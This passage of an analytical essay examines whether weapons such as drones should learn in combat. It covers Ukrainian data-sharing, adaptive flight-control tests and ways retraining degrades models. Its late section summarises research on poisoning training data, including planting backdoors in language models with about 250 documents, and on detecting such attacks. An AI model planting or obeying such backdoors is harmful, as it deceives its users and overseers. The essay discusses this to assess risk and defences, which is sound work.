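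Drones now stream video into DELTA, where operators log tanks, strikes and other events. People then label the footage under common rules that cover details such as resolution and season. A drone maker can ask for frames taken from the same height or at the same resolution as its own camera's, and use them to retrain a model inside the ministry's protected system. The team prefers small, specialised models, which have proved more accurate on drone footage than a single large one. Across the industry, small models also suit the cheap chips that drones carry.

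The team tests models on images kept separate from the training data. For a given tank, these show different colours, camouflage, bushes and anti-drone netting. Fakti.bg reports that models can go into drones once their accuracy has been verified, a check that in-field learning skips. The test can cover only disguises that somebody has thought of or already filmed. Fakti.bg also quotes the head of one company who puts the rate of false signals below 5%, but that figure comes from training and is weak evidence of how often models make mistakes in combat.

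The clearest published figure for an update cycle comes from Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that detects incoming drones and missiles and classifies them by sound. When a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to record enough examples, then retrains the model and updates all the sensors remotely. CSIS says only that visual models are retrained frequently. Steckler reports that Ukraine has cut testing and approval for unmanned systems from one or two years before 2022 to as little as two weeks, but that figure is for whole machines, not for each new version of their software. Mick Ryan describes daily software updates, but these may not involve target recognition.

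A week's delay matters because, in the update-delay model, it would limit a drone's average hit probability to 0.50 against an enemy who changes tactics every two weeks. But Zvook spends that week collecting recordings, so dropping human approval would not shorten it. A sensor that learned by itself would also have to wait until it had heard the new drone often enough. Fleet learning could pool examples faster, but so can a central team with a good data link. A weapon that could learn reliably from two or three examples would change this comparison, although CSIS notes that engineers are already adopting training methods that need less data.

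Data-sharing has grown quickly. In March 2026, The Decoder's *Ukraine opens its battlefield data to allies to train AI models* reported that a new platform would give allies constantly updated datasets, with millions of labelled images from tens of thousands of combat flights. By June, more than 100 Ukrainian companies were training AI on combat data through a programme called Brave1 Dataroom, according to UNN's *Понад 100 українських компаній отримали доступ до бойових даних для навчання ШІ* (2026). Avengers AI Labs, the platform that grew out of the DELTA work, holds more than 5 million labelled frames. According to the defence ministry, systems trained on this data analyse over 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time (Antoniuk, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*, 2026). The 70% figure does not measure how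 often the systems misidentify objects.

Britain is the first foreign country with access to the Avengers platform itself. Up to a dozen British companies may join about 30 Ukrainian ones. In return for free data, they must license the resulting software to the Ukrainian army. *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the companies cannot download the dataset, and that Ukraine removes identifying details and releases the footage after a delay. The delay protects soldiers who are still fighting, but outside companies then train their models on footage of disguises the enemy may already have stopped using.

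### The US military's missing data

In the war with Iran that began in early 2026, the United States used AI mainly to find and process targets. Its Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, relies mostly on computer vision. Steckler cites an official at the US agency for satellite intelligence, who said computer vision had raised the number of targets the military could process from under 100 a day to 1,000. The official said adding Claude, Anthropic's language model, had raised it to 5,000. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. If these figures are right, Maven could process targets far faster than the military was attacking them, and a faster or more adaptive version would not have led to many more strikes. Steckler adds that the United States has struggled to get good strategic results from the bombing.

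Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and human oversight. Several would hold up a Ukrainian-style update cycle at almost every step. The US Navy records only a tiny fraction of the data that its warships produce. In 2024, the manager of an Army AI programme said that the service's data was scattered and unlabelled. In May 2025, the Pentagon cut the staff of its weapons-testing office by nearly 74% and its budget by 80%. And an update that passes its tests still has to win over its users. During fighting with Yemen's Houthi forces in 2024, a US warship captain postponed an AI software update because of doubts about relying on the system in combat. (The captain was acting as one more gate, and perhaps a sensible one.)

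News of failure also does not always get back up the chain of command. The US Army spent about a decade trying to pair Shadow drones with Apache helicopters. Units began leaving the Shadows at home when they deployed, yet the Army continued the programme until 2025 and kept publishing papers praising the combination. A faster retraining pipeline would not have fixed this problem, because the people who knew about it had no good way to report it.

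Ukraine can move faster partly because its drones are cheap. "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it," a Ukrainian soldier told Steckler. That policy is workable when a faulty drone falls into a field, but much less so when it attacks the wrong vehicle. Steckler accepts field testing for cheap machines with narrow tasks, but wants close scrutiny of anything that carries out complex operations by itself. He warns against rushing, citing the Switchblade, an American attack drone that performed poorly in Ukraine because early testing had not prepared it for the jamming there.

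Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has more than 500,000 hours of driving data from the places where its cars will operate. No army has anything similar for a country where it has never fought. Supporters of in-field learning can fairly point to this gap, since a weapon on an unfamiliar battlefield has little to learn from except what it encounters there. But that is also where there would be the least evidence about how its learning would turn out.

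### Has a weapon already learned in combat?

The CSIS study gives no example of a drone learning by itself in combat. It describes the technology in use as limited to basic recognition and tracking, and where it explains how a model improved, engineers did the retraining. One passage seems to suggest that drones do learn by themselves, stating that machine learning allows a system "to learn from each operation" and that reinforcement learning can pick up new enemy tactics. The passage makes most sense as a description of the whole cycle, including the work people do.

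The closest documented behaviour to learning in combat is adjustment within fixed bounds. The Vector, a German reconnaissance drone, scans for another frequency when Russian forces jam the one it is using. The V-BAT, an American drone, works out its position from whichever sensors still function. In 2024 it flew 95 kilometres into contested territory and located a Russian air-defence battery for a rocket strike. Neither drone is reported to have changed the rules by which it adapts. Even this limited flexibility is useful. Russian jamming defeated the Skydio X2, an earlier American drone that could not change frequency, and Skydio made more than 30 visits to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024 while it developed a better one.

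The lack of a public case is weak evidence that none exists. Ukrainian officials refused to tell CSIS what technology their long-range drones use, and Ukrainian companies encrypt onboard software so that Russia cannot copy it. An attack drone usually destroys its own computer when it explodes. Electronic warfare is even harder to judge from outside, because a jammer that learned to recognise a new radio signal would leave no crater or video for a journalist to examine. Its owner would also have reason to keep quiet, since an enemy who knew it was learning could feed it false signals.

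There is some reason to think that in-field learning is not yet common in small attack drones. According to Steckler, the best object-recognition models that run on small onboard computers perform about 30% worse than their laboratory versions, and training a model generally takes more computing power than running one. Investigators could get firmer evidence if they found several unexploded drones from the same batch with readable computers, as in Zaporizhzhia, and compared the models' weights. Identical weights would suggest a frozen model, but if the weights differed, investigators would first need to rule out an ordinary software update between launches.

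## Have machines that adapt while operating worked in tests?

Engineers have tested machines that adjust themselves in operation since the 1950s, and the adjustment has often helped with steering and stability. Some tests are better evidence about learning than anything from combat, because NASA could fly the same aircraft with the adaptation on and off. Nearly all the tests since the 1950s concern how a machine moves, and none let the machine change what counted as a target.

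### The X-15 and the crash of 1967

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew between 1959 and 1968. A B-52 bomber released it at about 45,000 feet, and its highest flight reached 354,200 feet, where there is almost no air. In thick air, a small movement of the tail turns an aircraft sharply, but near the top of the climb the same movement barely turns it. An automatic stabiliser therefore needs a different gain at different heights. The gain sets how far the tail moves to correct a given error. If it is too low, the aircraft wallows, and if it is too high, each correction overshoots and causes a larger one.

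On two of the three X-15s, the pilot selected the control gains. The third had an adaptive system, the MH-96, that set them automatically. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the system raised each gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, a sign that the aircraft was close to instability, and then kept that oscillation below a preset size. It did not need airspeed readings or precise data on the aircraft's aerodynamics. It adjusted only three numbers, the gains for pitch, roll and yaw.

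The MH-96 flew 65 times. It did best during reentry, when it damped out the aircraft's swaying earlier than the fixed gains did. But its own gains often drifted from their best values, usually without the pilot noticing, and on two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. NASA traced these incidents to large signals that saturated the electronics and hid the small oscillation on which the adjustment depended, so the gain rose when it should have fallen.

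On 15 November 1967 the aircraft broke up and killed its pilot, Major Michael Adams. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, reconstruct the flight to the second:

1. At 10:31:07, one minute after launch, a motor in a wing-tip experiment began arcing and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Managers had not required environmental tests of such equipment.
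2. Adams reported warning lights for the computer and instruments at 10:31:28, and a minute later the loss of his pitch and roll dampers. Ground control carried on with the experiments and told him he was looking "real good".
3. The nose drifted to the right. Adams had switched his main attitude display to a rarely used mode, and he seems to have read it as if it were in the normal one. He also took manual control of the small steering rockets without disengaging the MH-96, as he was supposed to.
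4. At 10:34:01 he reported a spin. After three turns, the aircraft came out of it into an upside-down dive.
5. At 10:34:37 the MH-96 began swinging the control surfaces back and forth to their limits, as fast as they could move. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds later.

Barshi and colleagues trace the start of this accident to the electrical fault, not the adaptive system, and they think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it. But the aircraft had already left the spin when the controls began to oscillate, and they attribute its destruction to the loads from that oscillation. NASA describes the last seconds as saturation, in which corrections in one axis used up the tail's movement and left none for the other. In either account, an adjustment that had worked on dozens of flights failed in violent motion, when the pilot most needed it.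 Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call this the first and only aerospace flight accident to kill crew aboard a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

The MH-96 also made problems harder for its pilots to notice. It corrected for changes in trim so smoothly that they lost familiar cues, and they generally did not notice when electronic components failed, partly because changes in the gains compensated. Such compensation is useful, but it could leave someone supervising an armed robot from ten kilometres away with no sign of trouble until the robot can no longer correct for it.

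Research on adaptive control continued after the crash. According to *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), researchers learned hard lessons about the trade-off between performance and stability, and turned to adaptive controllers whose stability they could analyse. NASA also drew on the X-15 for the control system of its Space Launch System rocket, according to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*.

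### An F-15 that learned in flight

In 2006 NASA began flying a heavily modified F-15 with a neural network that learned in the air. The control software compared the aircraft's motion with that of an ideal, well-behaved aircraft, and the network added a correction to shrink the difference. Its weights followed this rule:

$$\dot{W} = -G\,\big(U B + L\,|U|\,W\big)$$

Here $W$ is the weights, $U$ the error, $B$ the network's inputs and $G$ the speed of learning. The term $UB$ is the usual training step, and the other term, scaled by $L$, pulls the weights back towards zero so that they do not grow without limit. The computer applied the rule 80 times a second. Engineers capped every weight and made the network ignore errors below a threshold, called a dead zone. Safety monitors on a separate processor could disengage the network, an arrangement similar to later run-time assurance.

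In one set of flights, testers deliberately made the aircraft less stable by changing how its small front wings responded. The learning network was given no information about what had gone wrong. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports the phase margin, which is roughly how much extra lag the control loop can take before it becomes unstable. At the mildest setting, the margin was 47 degrees with or without learning. At the most severe setting flown both with and without learning, the margin was 46 degrees with it and 17 without.

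But when Bosworth had the pilot repeat a manoeuvre in which he moved the stick back and forth faster and faster, the weights kept changing until one reached its cap. The aircraft now followed the ideal model more closely, but its margin against fast oscillations had shrunk. More learning could eventually have set the airframe vibrating. The learning rule included tracking error but not stability, so it kept reducing the error even as the aircraft became less stable. Normal flying would not include the fastest part of that manoeuvre, but Bosworth notes that abrupt evasive moves or gusts, both of which a combat aircraft will meet, might have a similar effect.

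The network did worse when engineers simulated a jammed tail surface. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes's *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* reports that two pilots flew in formation and graded the handling from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Learning did not consistently improve the handling. One pilot gave roll control a 7 in two of the three versions of the failure, because his corrections and the aircraft's response had started to amplify each other. The cause was a single weight, which had grown to keep roll commands from disturbing pitch and had distorted the roll response. A larger value of another weight would have fixed this, but the roll errors were too small to get past the dead zone, which engineers had added to prevent overlearning, so the network did not make the correction.

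The pilots were learning too. One of them graded precise formation flying with the jammed tail at 5 on his first attempt and 3 on a later one (lower is better), both with the network off. If testers had compared his first flight without the network to a later flight with it, they would have attributed the effect of his practice to the network.

NASA engineers then redesigned the network on the ground. They changed its inputs, simplified the dead zones, slowed the learning during violent manoeuvres and made the weights decay. Burken, Hanson and colleagues report in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* that the largest roll-rate error with a jammed tail fell from about 14 degrees per second without learning to 7 with the new network. Average pilot grades for formation flying, where lower is better, were 4 without learning, 5 with the original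 network and 3 with the new one. Pilots gave only a few grades, so the roll error is the better evidence. The network adapted in flight, but people had to work out what was wrong with how it adapted, and they tested the new version before relying on it.

*L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (2021) describes later flight tests in which an aircraft learned while it was unstable. A pilot could no longer hand-fly it through a quiet learning phase, so the system had to learn and control the aircraft at the same time. The onboard model soon detected the instability and changed the gain, while a separate adaptive correction kept the aircraft stable.

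### Learning less, faster

More recent designs do most of the learning beforehand and leave only a small part to change in use. Neural-Fly, a drone controller from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), is a good example. Wind pushes a drone about in ways that are hard to calculate, but the physics is common to all winds. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, trained a network on 12 minutes of flight in six wind conditions and then froze it. In the air, the drone estimates the force of the wind as

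$$\hat{f} = \phi(x)\,\hat{a}$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the output of the frozen network for the drone's current motion, and $\hat{a}$ is a short list of coefficients. Only the coefficients change. In a wind tunnel, at speeds up to 12.1 metres per second, the drone strayed from its path 66% less than with a standard nonlinear controller. It also beat two other adaptive controllers, by 42% and 35%. If those averages can be combined, and the standard controller's error is set at 100, the other adaptive methods come out at about 59 and 52 and Neural-Fly at 34. Adapting at all brought most of the gain, and training beforehand brought the rest.

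O'Connell and colleagues did not let the whole network learn in flight because that would have been too slow for the control loop and could have produced unpredictable outputs that made the drone unstable.

*MAGIC-VFM* (2024) extends the approach to ground vehicles, with a frozen image network that tells one kind of terrain from another. Its adaptation rule spells out what "learning" means in such systems:

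$$\dot{\hat\theta} = -\lambda\hat\theta \;-\; \Gamma H^{\top}R^{-1}\big(H\hat\theta - y\big) \;+\; \Gamma H^{\top}s$$

The first term slowly shrinks the coefficients $\hat\theta$ towards zero at rate $\lambda$. The middle term corrects them when the predicted disturbance $H\hat\theta$ differs from the measured one, $y$, and the last term corrects them when the vehicle deviates from its intended motion by $s$. $\Gamma$ and $R$ set how strongly each measurement counts. *MAGIC-VFM* includes a proof that the errors shrink exponentially until they are within a fixed bound. The bound is wider if the trained model is poor or the true coefficients change quickly.

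In September 2026, Kim, Brenes and colleagues applied the same approach to a load that moves by itself. In *Statistical Learning of Contractive Dynamical Representations for Composite Adaptive Control*, they drove a tracked vehicle prone to slipping that carried a tank of sloshing liquid and a pendulum. Their controller learned beforehand how the load responds to manoeuvres. During the drive, the trained networks stayed fixed while the controller estimated the state of the slosh and countered its push in advance. Overall, the vehicle followed its course better than it did with controllers that assumed the disturbance would simply fade.

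### Damaged robots and boats

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has aimed this kind of work at combat damage. Its Learning Introspective Control (LINC) programme is meant to let vehicles, ships and drone swarms update their control laws in real time after events that nobody predicted at the design stage, while keeping the operator informed. DARPA's *Learning Introspective Control* also argues that, because military machines last for decades, continual adaptation to changing missions and theatres would bring a strategic advantage.

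In 2023, researchers tested small Army robots at Sandia National Laboratories. Peraton (2025), one of the contractors, reports that a robot completed a rocky course with its adaptive controller but drove off the course without it. According to DARPA's *Researchers Develop Missing LINC to Help Vehicles Adapt to Unknowns* (2024), in a maneuver its makers had not planned, a robot with damaged treads turned its body like a sail so that the wind helped push it up a slope. Peraton describes what seems to be the same event only as compensating for high wind when the robot could not turn.

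DARPA called such behaviour a pleasant surprise, which was reasonable on an obstacle course. But it also means that a robot that learns only how to move can still produce manoeuvres no tester has seen. That is tolerable if the robot stays inside its assigned area and does not run anyone over. People can check both conditions without predicting how it will use the wind.

The 2025 trials moved to the sea, or near it. In June, Peraton's controller ran a crane on a moving platform that imitated a ship in heavy waves, and lowered a cylinder standing in for a missile into a silo without hitting the rim. Late in the year, Aurora Flight Sciences, a Boeing company working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had a 1.5-metre boat hold its position beside a 5-metre one through wind and thruster failures:

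| Control of the small boat | Time in the safe zone | Cut in recovery time after a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 63% | – |
| Human with AI assistance | 82% | 34% |
| AI steering, human setting speed and position | 94% | 61% |

The 34% figure comes from Unmanned Systems Technology's *Aurora Flight Sciences Demonstrates AI Control on USVs*. Time outside the safe zone fell from 37% with a person at the controls to 6% with Aurora's adaptive machine, which would matter a great deal to a sailor passing fuel lines between ships. The result is weaker evidence that learning helped, because any quick autopilot might have beaten the person. Measuring what the learning added would require running the same controller with its settings frozen, as NASA did with the F-15.

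### Jammers and AI pilots

Electronic warfare comes closer to the tactical problem. In the early 2010s DARPA started two programmes, Adaptive Radar Countermeasures and Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare, to find ways to counter unfamiliar radars and radio links during a mission instead of waiting for a new threat library. Such a system would change its model of the enemy's signal and how it jams it. Its feedback is less reliable than a drone's measurement of the wind, because a radar that goes quiet may have been jammed, switched off or moved to another frequency. A convincing test would therefore need a radar crew who knew the jammer was learning and tried to mislead it, not just a fixed set of simulated radars.

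AI pilots have instead adapted through gated updates. DARPA flew them on the X-62A, a modified F-16, and in 2025 Saab flew Centaur, an AI pilot made by the German company Helsing, on a Gripen E fighter. Engineers train these pilots on the ground and change their software between flights, and the updates can come quickly.

This method has its own weakness, since a pilot trained in simulation also learns the simulation's errors. Shephard Media's *Lockheed Martin to work with DARPA on AI effort* reports a $4.6 million contract under a DARPA programme that is developing simulation models and AI agents for long-range missions with several aircraft. The programme aims to match the models more closely to real systems. Even a well-studied aircraft can differ from its model. Bosworth notes in summary slides on the F-15 that the aircraft was more stable in flight than the aerodynamic model had predicted.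 Learning in the air avoids that mismatch, but engineers can also use flight data to correct it before the next sortie.

### From steering to targeting

In the machines that did adapt while operating, people kept the purpose of the movement out of the learning:

| Machine | What changed in operation | What people set |
|---|---|---|
| X-15 | Three control gains | The response wanted from the aircraft |
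| F-15 | Capped network weights | The ideal motion, and the pilot's commands |
| Neural-Fly drone | Coefficients for wind effects | The path to fly |
| LINC boat | Control laws | Speed, position and the safe zone |

All of these are on or near the "adjustment within fixed bounds" rung of the ladder. The LINC robots come closest to leaving it, because they did some things their makers had not foreseen. A drone that learns to recognise tanks covered with tyres is on the next rung up, and there are good reasons to doubt that success on the lower rung carries over to it.

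A drone learning to steer gets unusually reliable feedback. Neural-Fly can compare the drone's actual position with its intended one many times a second, and no one is manipulating the wind to deceive it. A drone judging its own attacks rarely gets such clear feedback. Bad steering also tends to make the aircraft wobble, which a monitor can detect and respond to by turning off the learning. A drone that has mistakenly learned to attack tractors still flies normally, so monitoring its flight would not reveal the mistake.

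Neural-Fly's design would be harder to apply to recognising disguised vehicles than to flying in wind. It works because all winds obey the same physics, which six examples were enough to capture, whereas an enemy picks each new disguise because it has little in common with the last. Supporters could still sensibly propose freezing a large vision network and letting only a few coefficients in its last layer learn, much as Neural-Fly does. The drone might then adapt to a new disguise from a handful of examples, and it would probably learn faster than if the whole network were retrained. But those few coefficients would decide which vehicles the drone attacks.

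The failures in these tests are easier to generalize to targeting than the successes. The original F-15 network received accurate feedback 80 times a second, had capped weights and faced no enemy, yet it still made the aircraft harder for one pilot to fly. A network that learned to recognize targets would have to do better with less accurate and less frequent feedback, looser limits on its weights, and an enemy to contend with.

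## How can learning in the field make a weapon worse?

A weapon that learns in the field can get worse even when its goal stays the same and its software runs as designed. Each update may reduce the weapon's error in situations it has just encountered, yet move its behaviour further from the behaviour people tested. Engineers call this gradual change "drift". Researchers have measured its main causes in robot arms, image classifiers and language models. None of these systems was a weapon, but the mechanisms do not depend on what a network is used for.

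### Learning new cases, losing old ones

Suppose the tank-hunting drone spends a week in a valley where crews have covered every tank with tyres, and it updates itself on what it sees. It recognises those tanks with the same weights it uses to recognise tanks in snow and under netting. Each update changes those weights, but none of the new pictures shows snow, so the loss stays low even if the drone can no longer find a tank in snow. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a similar problem in weapons that engineers tune by hand. Repeated tuning for one environment can lower performance in others that the training covered, and these failures are hard to detect because people cannot easily inspect how the model decides.

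Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, measured forgetting on real robot arms. They used human demonstrations to train one model on five tasks in sequence, then scored it on each task from 0 to 100. It averaged 31.4, compared with 86.9 for models trained on a single task each. It scored 85 on the last task but 20 on the first and 0 on the second, so anyone who tested only the newest skill would have thought the training had worked.

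The standard remedy is replay, which means keeping some old data and mixing it into the new training. With replay, the arms averaged 97.2, better than the separately trained models. Storing 2% of the demonstrations was enough to prevent forgetting on average, but when only 0.2% were stored, scores on earlier jobs fell by about 9 points. Earlier scores also fell, by 21 points, when only 5% of the training batches came from the store.

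Large models already trained on a lot of other data forget less. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that, in simulated robot tasks with 2% replay of old data, such models lost about 10 to 20 percentage points of success on earlier tasks, while small models trained from scratch lost 40 to 50. Without replay, the large models lost 70 points or more on one set of tasks, and penalising changes to the most important weights hardly helped. A few steps of retraining quickly restored the lost skills, so the network had kept much of the underlying knowledge. An engineer with the old data could therefore restore a drone's lost ability to operate in snow, but the drone might fly into snow before anyone retrains it.

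Replay works very well by the standards of this field, and a weapon could use it. But the drone would have to carry old pictures, which an enemy might recover from the wreck, and those pictures would have to be correctly labelled. In the robot-arm experiments, people supplied the demonstrations, but a drone that stored its own mistaken strikes would keep training itself to repeat them.

### Losing the ability to learn

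Besides forgetting old skills, a network can become worse at learning new ones after long training, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Psychologists saw it in small networks around 2000, and Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues showed in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) how severe it could be with modern methods. They trained a network on thousands of small tasks in a row, each requiring it to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses. On early tasks it got up to 88% right. The tasks did not become harder, but by the 2,000th the network did little better than a much simpler linear network, and with some settings it did worse.

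The researchers also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk on a floor whose friction changed every 2 million steps. With a standard learning method, the robot walked well until the first change and then got worse and worse. Even when the friction stayed constant, the robot eventually failed at every attempt.

In both experiments, many units in the networks had become almost inactive. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a tiny share of the least-used units to fresh random values during training. A reset unit has no influence on the output at first, so it does not disrupt what the network already does. Networks trained this way kept learning, apparently indefinitely.

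The problem has not gone away since. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, and regularly tested how well a copy could learn Vietnamese. Every model eventually became worse at it. The onset roughly followed this rule:

$$T = 1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.83}$$

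Here $P$ is the number of parameters and $T$ is the number of training blocks, each of 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), before the decline begins. Doubling a model's size therefore allows about 1.8 times as much training before the decline begins, but does not prevent it. Engineers can limit the growth of the weights or reset idle units, but Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found no single internal measurement that explained the loss in all their models.

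For most weapons, loss of plasticity is a weaker objection than forgetting. The smallest language models had processed about 40 billion tokens when their decline became visible, and an attack drone that explodes after half an hour will never train for nearly that long. Loss of plasticity could matter for a ground robot that serves for years, or for a fleet that keeps training one model and passes it to each new generation of drones. The small models that fit on a drone's computer would probably decline sooner than large ones.

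### Ten civilian trucks

Suppose a drone makes 100 strikes and 10 of them hit civilian trucks. Nobody reports back, so the software counts every strike as correct. The drone's log shows 100% accuracy when the true figure is 90%, and all 10 trucks enter the training data as military vehicles.

The next update raises the score the drone gives to trucks of that kind. If each update makes the drone 50% more likely to attack one (an illustrative rate) and traffic stays the same, the next three rounds of strikes will hit 15, about 23 and about 34 trucks, and the log will show no errors.

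Learning from strikes also gives the drone one-sided data. It collects examples only from vehicles it has attacked, and it labels all of them "military". A network can reduce its loss on such data by giving every vehicle, including tractors, a higher "military" score. Replaying old pictures of civilian vehicles would counteract this. But the drone gets no strike data from the tyre-covered tanks it flew past, so its strikes cannot teach it the disguise it most needs to learn. Dupoux and colleagues argue more broadly that learning by action depends on well-specified rewards, which natural settings rarely provide.

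Image researchers have studied almost the same loop, which they call test-time adaptation. A model retrains itself on unlabelled pictures, in many versions by treating its own guesses as the right answers. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on photographs spoiled by noise, blur, fog and other distortions. A frozen model identified 18.0% of them correctly. A model that retrained itself averaged 27.3% over a run of the usual length, but only 7.9% over a run 20 times as long. A tester who ran only the usual length would have had reason to choose the self-taught model, even though it did worse than the frozen one over the longer run.

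The self-taught model consisted of two copies of a network. One, the student, learned from labels produced by the other, the teacher, while the teacher slowly absorbed the student's weights. After $n$ updates, the teacher's weights are:

$$\theta^{t}_n=\beta^{n}\theta_0+(1-\beta)\sum_{i=1}^{n}\beta^{\,n-i}\theta^{s}_i$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the original weights, $\theta^{s}_i$ is the student's weights after update $i$, and $\beta$, usually 0.999, sets how slowly the teacher changes. With $\beta$ at 0.999, the original weights make up 37% of the teacher after 1,000 updates and less than 1% after 5,000. The rest comes from past students and includes their errors. If those errors make the teacher worse, its labels get worse too, and training on them degrades the student further.

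When Sójka and colleagues stopped updating the teacher, the student reached 31.3% on the long run. Slowing the teacher down was not enough. In one comparison, a teacher that changed at a tenth of the usual rate did better than the fixed one over 20 repetitions of the test but much worse over 100.

An even simpler remedy is to reset the model regularly. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, tested leading self-teaching methods on runs of 7.5 million images and found that all but one ended up less accurate than a frozen model. They then tried restoring the original weights after every 1,000 updates, which beat the other methods and averaged 37.9% accuracy across five tests, against 20.5% for the frozen model. A drone could reset its model every time it landed. It would lose useful lessons along with bad ones, but people could first copy the data and decide what was worth keeping.

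Press and colleagues' results also bear on how much of the network needs to learn. The frozen model scored 18.0% on the distorted photographs. Recalculating the averages that the network uses to normalise its inputs, without changing any learned weights, raised the score to 31.5%. Self-teaching with regular resets raised it to 46.5%. Nearly half of the gain therefore came from a correction that is much closer to adjustment within fixed bounds than self-teaching is.

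The other reply is to have someone outside the weapon confirm what it hit. Even a little confirmation can help a lot. *Test-Time Adaptation with Binary Feedback* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2025) tested an image model that was told whether its answer was right for only three pictures in every 64. Its accuracy rose to 87.2%, compared with 82.6% for the self-teaching part of the method alone and 57.2% for a frozen model. However, confirmation did not make up for bad design in other learners. On a harder test, two other methods received the same amount of feedback but fell to 20.9% and 2.2%, below the frozen model's 33.2%.

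The confirmations in that comparison were always correct. Lee and colleagues also used OpenAI's GPT-4o to supply labels for a rival method, and it was wrong 40% of the time on average. Newer models would probably do better, but a second AI with only the same camera's view of the smoke is a poor substitute for a person who knows what was in the truck. If a checker with a 40% error rate reviewed the 100 strikes, it would label four of the ten civilian trucks as military and 36 of the 90 military vehicles as civilian.

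It also matters which strikes people check. Lee and colleagues' method requested answers about the pictures on which the model was least certain. This makes efficient use of a few answers, but it can miss a civilian truck that the drone classifies as military with high confidence. Checking 20 of the 100 strikes at random would find two of the ten trucks on average. The other eight would stay in the training data unless the drone ignored all unconfirmed strikes, which would leave it only a fifth as many examples to learn from. Outside confirmation is therefore most useful as a condition for learning, because occasional corrections let most of the errors through.

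### When the enemy supplies the data

An opponent can also cause errors deliberately through data poisoning, which means feeding a learning system misleading examples so that it learns the wrong thing. Homeland Security Newswire lists camouflage, deception and electronic warfare as ways to create weaknesses in how a weapon adapts. If a learning weapon trains on a decoy, the effect can remain after the enemy removes the decoy, whereas a frozen model is fooled only while the decoy is in the field.

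An attacker may need surprisingly few examples to corrupt a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included poisoned documents meant to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. About 250 of these documents compromised all the models to a similar degree, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. People had often assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the data, which would make models with larger training sets harder to poison.

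The number 250 comes from tests on language models and can't be assumed to hold for a drone's camera software, which is a different kind of model and learns from pictures. The result also applies beyond in-field learning, because the language models learned from the poisoned data during ordinary training, before any use. An army that retrains its models on battlefield footage for a gated update runs a similar risk, though it has a chance to catch the poisoned data before the update is released.

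Corrupted training data can do wider damage when a model learns in stages. In *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on 100 categories in six batches. Corrupting 5% of all the training data, concentrated in one batch, cut overall accuracy from 48.8% to 39.9% and reduced accuracy on categories from earlier and later batches too. When a classifier learned all the categories together, the same corruption barely affected accuracy on categories whose data was left intact. The simulated attacker had no access to the model and knew nothing about the other batches.

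Poisoned data can also hide the damage it does. A machine that learns in the field may have only pictures from the stream it learns from to test itself on, so if the enemy has corrupted the stream, the test is corrupted too. In Pawlak and colleagues' experiments, the classifier scored reasonably well on such a test but much worse on clean pictures. If people chose a fixed set of clean test pictures before the mission, it would help expose the damage, at least for the kinds of vehicle in the set.

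Data filtering is the usual defence. Pawlak and colleagues saved the weights before each batch, measured how much the network changed during training, and restored the saved weights if the change was suspiciously large. This caught 80% of one type of attack and 60% of a subtler type. Their accuracy figures imply that it also discarded roughly 7% to 12% of the clean batches.

The detector in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) did better against rare attacks. It compares successive updates, and it found all ten poisoned batches among 100. Either the latest batch or the one before it could have caused an alarm, so the detector discards both updates. It needs access to the network's internals because, on one of the two image sets, the attacks barely changed the model's accuracy.

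Hu and Duan studied a broad class of methods that control how far each update may move the weights. They proved that none of these methods can guarantee that the learner will recover if an enemy keeps poisoning a constant share of the batches in a way that shifts the data, because a malicious shift can look statistically the same as a real change in the world. Storing clean examples helped against rare attacks, but in their experiments it did worse than the other methods when attacks were frequent.

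The proof assumes a strong attacker who knows the current state of the model, and the lack of a guarantee does not mean that every attack will succeed. Still, the proof describes the drone's problem well. A sudden fleet of tyre-covered tanks is a large shift in the data. A filter strict enough to reject staged decoys may also reject the tanks, and then the drone will not learn the enemy's new disguise. Filtering is useful against an enemy who can only occasionally interfere with the data, but less useful against one who decides what stands in the field every day.

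### A thousand drones

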